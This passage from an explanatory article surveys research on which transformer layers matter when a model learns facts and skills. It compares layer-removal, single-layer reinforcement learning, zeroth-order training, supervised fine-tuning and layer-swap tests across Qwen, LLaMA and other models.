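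Removing a layer is a more direct test of what the unedited model needs. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) reports experiments that disabled one layer at a time. Mathematics scores dropped sharply without layer 23 in Qwen models, or without layer 15 or 18 in Llama models. The same layers mattered in the pretrained models and after further training, including reinforcement learning. Removing critical layers lowered mathematics accuracy by up to 80% but affected factual recall less, which suggests that the layers specialise, according to the paper.

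The damage could have other explanations. Removing a layer also gives every later layer inputs unlike those it received in training, so the loss of that layer's function may not explain all the damage. Small errors also add up over the many steps of a worked solution but hardly show in a one-word answer.

### 160 places for a new fact

ROME's formula is designed for one kind of matrix, but ordinary fine-tuning can change any part of a network, so it allows a broader test. Before choosing where LocFT-BF should edit, Yang and colleagues tried five options in every layer of three models: the whole layer, the attention part, the feed-forward part, the up-projection and the down-projection. In LLaMA-3-8B, which has 32 layers, this gave 160 locations. They fine-tuned each one separately on the same 1,000 ZsRE edits.

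Nearly all the locations learned the edits almost perfectly. Down-projections were the most consistent, but attention also worked in most layers, even though causal tracing had shown it playing only a small role at the subject's name. The researchers concluded that the capacity to acquire facts is spread broadly through the model. This conclusion is about learning new facts and would hold even if the model had stored all its old facts in one place.

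The locations differed more on the other measures. Generalisation to reworded questions peaked early, around layers 3 to 8, fell in the middle layers and had a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. General ability also had an early and a late peak, but the late one was higher. Tuning a whole layer or its whole feed-forward part led to better generalisation than tuning a single projection matrix, but did more damage to general ability.

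Yang and colleagues gave priority to general ability, reasoning that extra training examples can improve generalisation later. They therefore chose layer 22 in LLaMA-3-8B, layer 23 in Mistral-7B and layer 6 in Qwen2.5-7B. Someone who cared more about reworded questions would have chosen earlier layers in LLaMA. The choices more likely reflect the researchers' priorities and how well each model works after changes to different layers than where each model stores facts. If they did show where facts are stored, LLaMA's would be two-thirds of the way through the network and Qwen's near the start.

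### Reinforcement learning in a single layer

Skills might depend on particular layers more than facts do. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, tested this in July 2026 by training language models with reinforcement learning, first with all the weights free to change and then with only one layer free at a time. They defined the contribution of layer l as

C(l) = (A_l − A₀) / (A_full − A₀)

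where A₀ is the original model's score, A_full is the score after training all the weights, and A_l is the score after training only layer l. For example, if full training raises accuracy from 40% to 60% and training layer 15 alone raises it to 58%, the contribution of layer 15 is 0.9. If training layer 15 alone gives 62%, its contribution is 1.1.

The experiments covered seven models from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families on mathematics, programming and tasks in which the model acts as an agent. They used three training algorithms, including GRPO, which compares the reward for each sampled answer with the average for a group of answers, and two related methods called Dr. GRPO and GiGPO. Training a single layer could recover most of the gain from full training, and sometimes exceeded it. The best layers to train were in the middle of the network, while layers near the input and output contributed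 much less. Layer rankings correlated strongly across datasets, tasks, algorithms and the two model families.

That consistency gives developers a reasonable first guess about which layer to train. But Alibaba made both families, so their agreement is weaker evidence about language models in general than agreement between unrelated models would be.

Layer contributions can also add up to more than 1, so they aren't shares of a total. If ten layers could each recover 90% of the gain on their own, their contributions would add up to 9. A high contribution shows that training that layer alone is enough to get most of the gain. It doesn't show that full training improves the model mainly by changing that layer, or that the layer already contained the skill.

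Freezing layers shows which ones training needs. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) describes this test on models that take both images and text. Freezing the late layers during reinforcement learning removed much of the improvement, while freezing the early layers gave a better model than training every layer. A layer can look important in one of these tests and unimportant in the other. For example, if either of two layers can learn a skill, each has a high contribution, but freezing one does no harm because the other can learn the skill instead.

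### Why the middle?

A change in the middle of the network can use the representation of the problem that earlier layers have built from the prompt, and later layers can still work with the result. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) separates the effect of position from other differences between layers. It adds a small trained LoRA update at one layer of Ouro-1.4B, a model that can pass its vectors through the same stack of layers several times, and measures reach, the number of lines of a problem the model can handle.

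With one pass through the layers, an update at layer 20 had no effect. With four passes, updates at layer 6 and layer 20 each raised the model's reach to at least 24 lines. When the researchers switched the update on only in the last pass, reach was 21.6 lines for layer 6 and 2.6 for layer 20, compared with 2.5 for the original model. The update at layer 20 had learned the format of the answers, but it failed without a later pass because the middle layers, which do the necessary computation, had already run. Another pass let those layers use what the update had added.

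Reinforcement learning also seems to change a model's internal vectors most in the middle layers. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on a game reorganised the vectors around layer 12, while those in early and late layers stayed comparatively stable. Training reduced a measure of how strongly the vectors differed between turns of the game from 5,285 to 316 at layer 12, but the measure was still above 5,000 in some late layers. This fits Zhang and colleagues' ranking, though the vectors at layer 12 also depend on all the layers before it, so they can change a great deal even if layer 12's own weights don't change.

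In robot control, the effects of a local update can spread widely. In *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer*, Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. It has an 18-layer language part and an 18-layer "action expert" that plans the movements. On five simulated tasks, the original model succeeded 40–60% of the time. Training one of the action expert's later layers worked about as well as training all the layers in both parts.

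The choice of layer mattered more in the language part. On one task, final success ranged from 88% to 95% across the layers of the action expert, and from 49% to 93% across those of the language part. In three tasks with a real robot, the model with one trained layer succeeded in all 30 trials of each task, as did the fully trained model. (Every run also trained two helper networks, one to adjust the proposed movements and one to judge them. In the simulated tasks, the model with one trained layer improved without their help too, though more slowly on some of them.)

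Jia and colleagues also measured how much attention the model paid to different inputs while planning a movement. After they trained one layer of the action expert, later layers paid more attention to the planned actions and less to the words of the instruction. The overall pattern resembled that of full training. The later layers' weights had not changed, but they responded differently because their inputs had. The new behaviour therefore depended on many layers, even though the researchers had trained only one.

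### Three kinds of training, three different layers

Zhang and colleagues' ranking comes from reinforcement learning, and other kinds of training favour other layers. The clearest case is zeroth-order training, which saves memory by doing without gradients. It moves the weights slightly in a random direction z, then the same distance the other way, and compares the losses:

ĝ = z · [L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)] / 2ε

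Here ε sets the size of the movement, and training uses ĝ in place of the gradient. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dominant-Layer ZO*, trained one layer at a time this way and found that a single layer did far better than the rest. The best layer was layer 1 in LLaMA2-7B and layer 6 in Qwen3-8B, regardless of the task. On COPA, a test of cause-and-effect reasoning, only four of LLaMA2-7B's 32 layers improved the model when trained.

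Training all of LLaMA2-7B's weights without gradients raised its average score over nine tasks from 51.3 to 71.9, and training only layer 1 this way raised it to 72.4. Ordinary full fine-tuning reached 81.4. Training one layer at a time with ordinary gradients improved the model for most layers, and no layer consistently stood out. The model and the tasks were the same, so layer 1's dominance came from the training method and can't be evidence that layer 1 holds the skills these tasks need.

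Yu and colleagues attribute the best layer's success to its strong effect on the loss and its early position, which let its changes pass through nearly all the other layers. Zeroth-order training learns only from changes in the loss, so it learns little from a layer if small random changes to that layer barely affect the loss. Layer 30 of LLaMA2-7B also had a noticeable effect on the loss but trained poorly, so affecting the loss isn't enough on its own. The best layer was also the first in which a few components of the output vector exceeded 1,000 times the average. A developer can therefore find this layer by running the model on a few examples, without any training.

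In supervised fine-tuning, the layers that change most are not the best ones to train. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base models with versions that their developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The attention weights and the internal vectors both differed most in the top layers. In OLMo2-32B, the similarity between the two versions' vectors stayed above 0.98 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for the first 56 layers and fell to about 0.94 in the last one.

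The size of a change does not show where learning happens, because the top layers change most but were not the best place to train. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models with LoRA, training only a block of middle layers gave 37.5% accuracy on GSM8K school mathematics, compared with about 28% for training every layer. Training only the bottom fifth or the top fifth of the layers gave worse results. They conclude that new information fits in with existing knowledge in the middle layers, while in the top layers it overwrites existing knowledge and causes most of the forgetting.

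The evidence for the last part of that conclusion is indirect, and another study provides evidence against it. In *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)*, Patil, Dennis and colleagues (2026) trained only late layers and found almost no forgetting. Their method calculates the error at the model's output and applies it directly to the feed-forward weights of those layers, as if the layers in between passed it back unchanged. This approximation is usable only near the end of the network. In the last quarter of six models, the approximate gradient had an average cosine similarity of 0.47 to 0.59 with the true gradient.

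They trained three models on 50 million tokens of scientific, mathematical or biomedical text. The table shows the change in the average score on four general benchmarks, in points. The figures for the other two methods are averages over three runs.

| Model | Late layers trained | Late layers only | All weights | LoRA in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 27–31 of 32 | +0.91 | −6.19 | −2.69 |
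| Qwen3-8B | 28–31 of 36 | −0.14 | −0.46 | −0.68 |
| Falcon3-7B | 21–27 of 28 | −0.22 | −2.56 | −3.96 |

The unusual training method might have protected the benchmarks, so Patil and colleagues also ran ordinary fine-tuning on the same late layers. OLMo gained 0.94 points, almost the same as before, so the protection came mainly from the choice of layers. Full training was also much less predictable on OLMo, where one run lost 1.5 points and the other two lost more than 8.

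In Yang and colleagues' sweep, inserting facts into later layers also preserved general ability best. The two results make it hard to blame forgetting on changes in the top layers alone. Large changes there may accompany forgetting in a fully trained model without causing most of it. But the studies used different data. Zhao and colleagues studied models that had learned to follow instructions, while Patil and colleagues continued training on ordinary documents, which may disturb the top layers less.

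### The same model under different tests

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what the corrections have to do. If a new skill depends on several further steps of computation, the change has to come before the layers that carry out those steps. A change of answer format can be made in a late layer. A late layer is also better suited to adding a fact without disturbing anything else, because fewer layers remain for side effects to spread through.

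The procedures also measure different things. Weight changes tend to be large where the gradient is large, which may be close to the loss. Removing a layer does the most damage when other layers depend on it. Training a layer alone works well if the layer is flexible and the rest of the network can use its new output. These properties needn't belong to the same layer, and in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B they don't seem to.

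*What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) reports that LoRA training changed layers 28 to 35 of this model most, with the largest changes usually in the last three. Yu and colleagues found that layer 6 was best for training without gradients. In two larger Qwen3 models, the layers that LoRA changed most were mostly different from the layers that mattered most when the researchers disabled them. For Qwen3-14B, layer 6 was the only one on both lists:

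| Model | Changed most by LoRA | Most important when disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1–6, 37–39 | 0, 6, 8, 17, 29, 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4–6, 60–63 | 0, 1, 6, 45–48, 63 |

*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that which layers mattered varied with the task, the measure used and the model.

Even two tests that sound alike can rank layers differently. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) looked for layers that could be removed to make a model smaller. The replacement test copied one layer's weights over another's, while the interchange test swapped the two layers so that they ran in the opposite order. Both tests measured how far the model's word predictions moved from the original ones.

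If layer f adds 1 to a number and layer g adds 5, swapping them changes nothing, because both orders add 6. Copying f over g reduces the total added to 2, and copying g over f raises it to 10. The layers are therefore perfectly equivalent under the interchange test but quite different under the replacement test. Both results are right, because the interchange test measures whether the layers' order matters, while the replacement test measures whether one layer can replace the other.

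When Garcia used each test to choose the same number of layers to remove from Qwen3-8B, removing those chosen by the interchange test did several times less damage. He also tried a common measure of how similar the layers' internal vectors are. It selected layer 7, whose removal raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by 9.6%. The interchange test selected layer 17, whose removal raised perplexity by 2.5%. With three layers removed, perplexity rose by 24.3% using the similarity measure and 10.2% using the interchange test.

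In Llama-3.1-8B, the replacement and interchange tests were equally useful for choosing which layers to remove, even though they gave different distances between layers. The tests also agreed in GPT-2 Medium, an older and smaller model. In two Pythia models, the gap between the tests grew over successive training checkpoints. A ranking of layers from one model or checkpoint may therefore not apply to another, even with the same test.

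Averaging two layers' weights changed the model's predictions more than either kind of swap, sometimes by orders of magnitude, even for layers that had looked nearly equivalent. The likely reason is that similar functions can have very different weights, which is also why the midpoint failed in the two-weight network.
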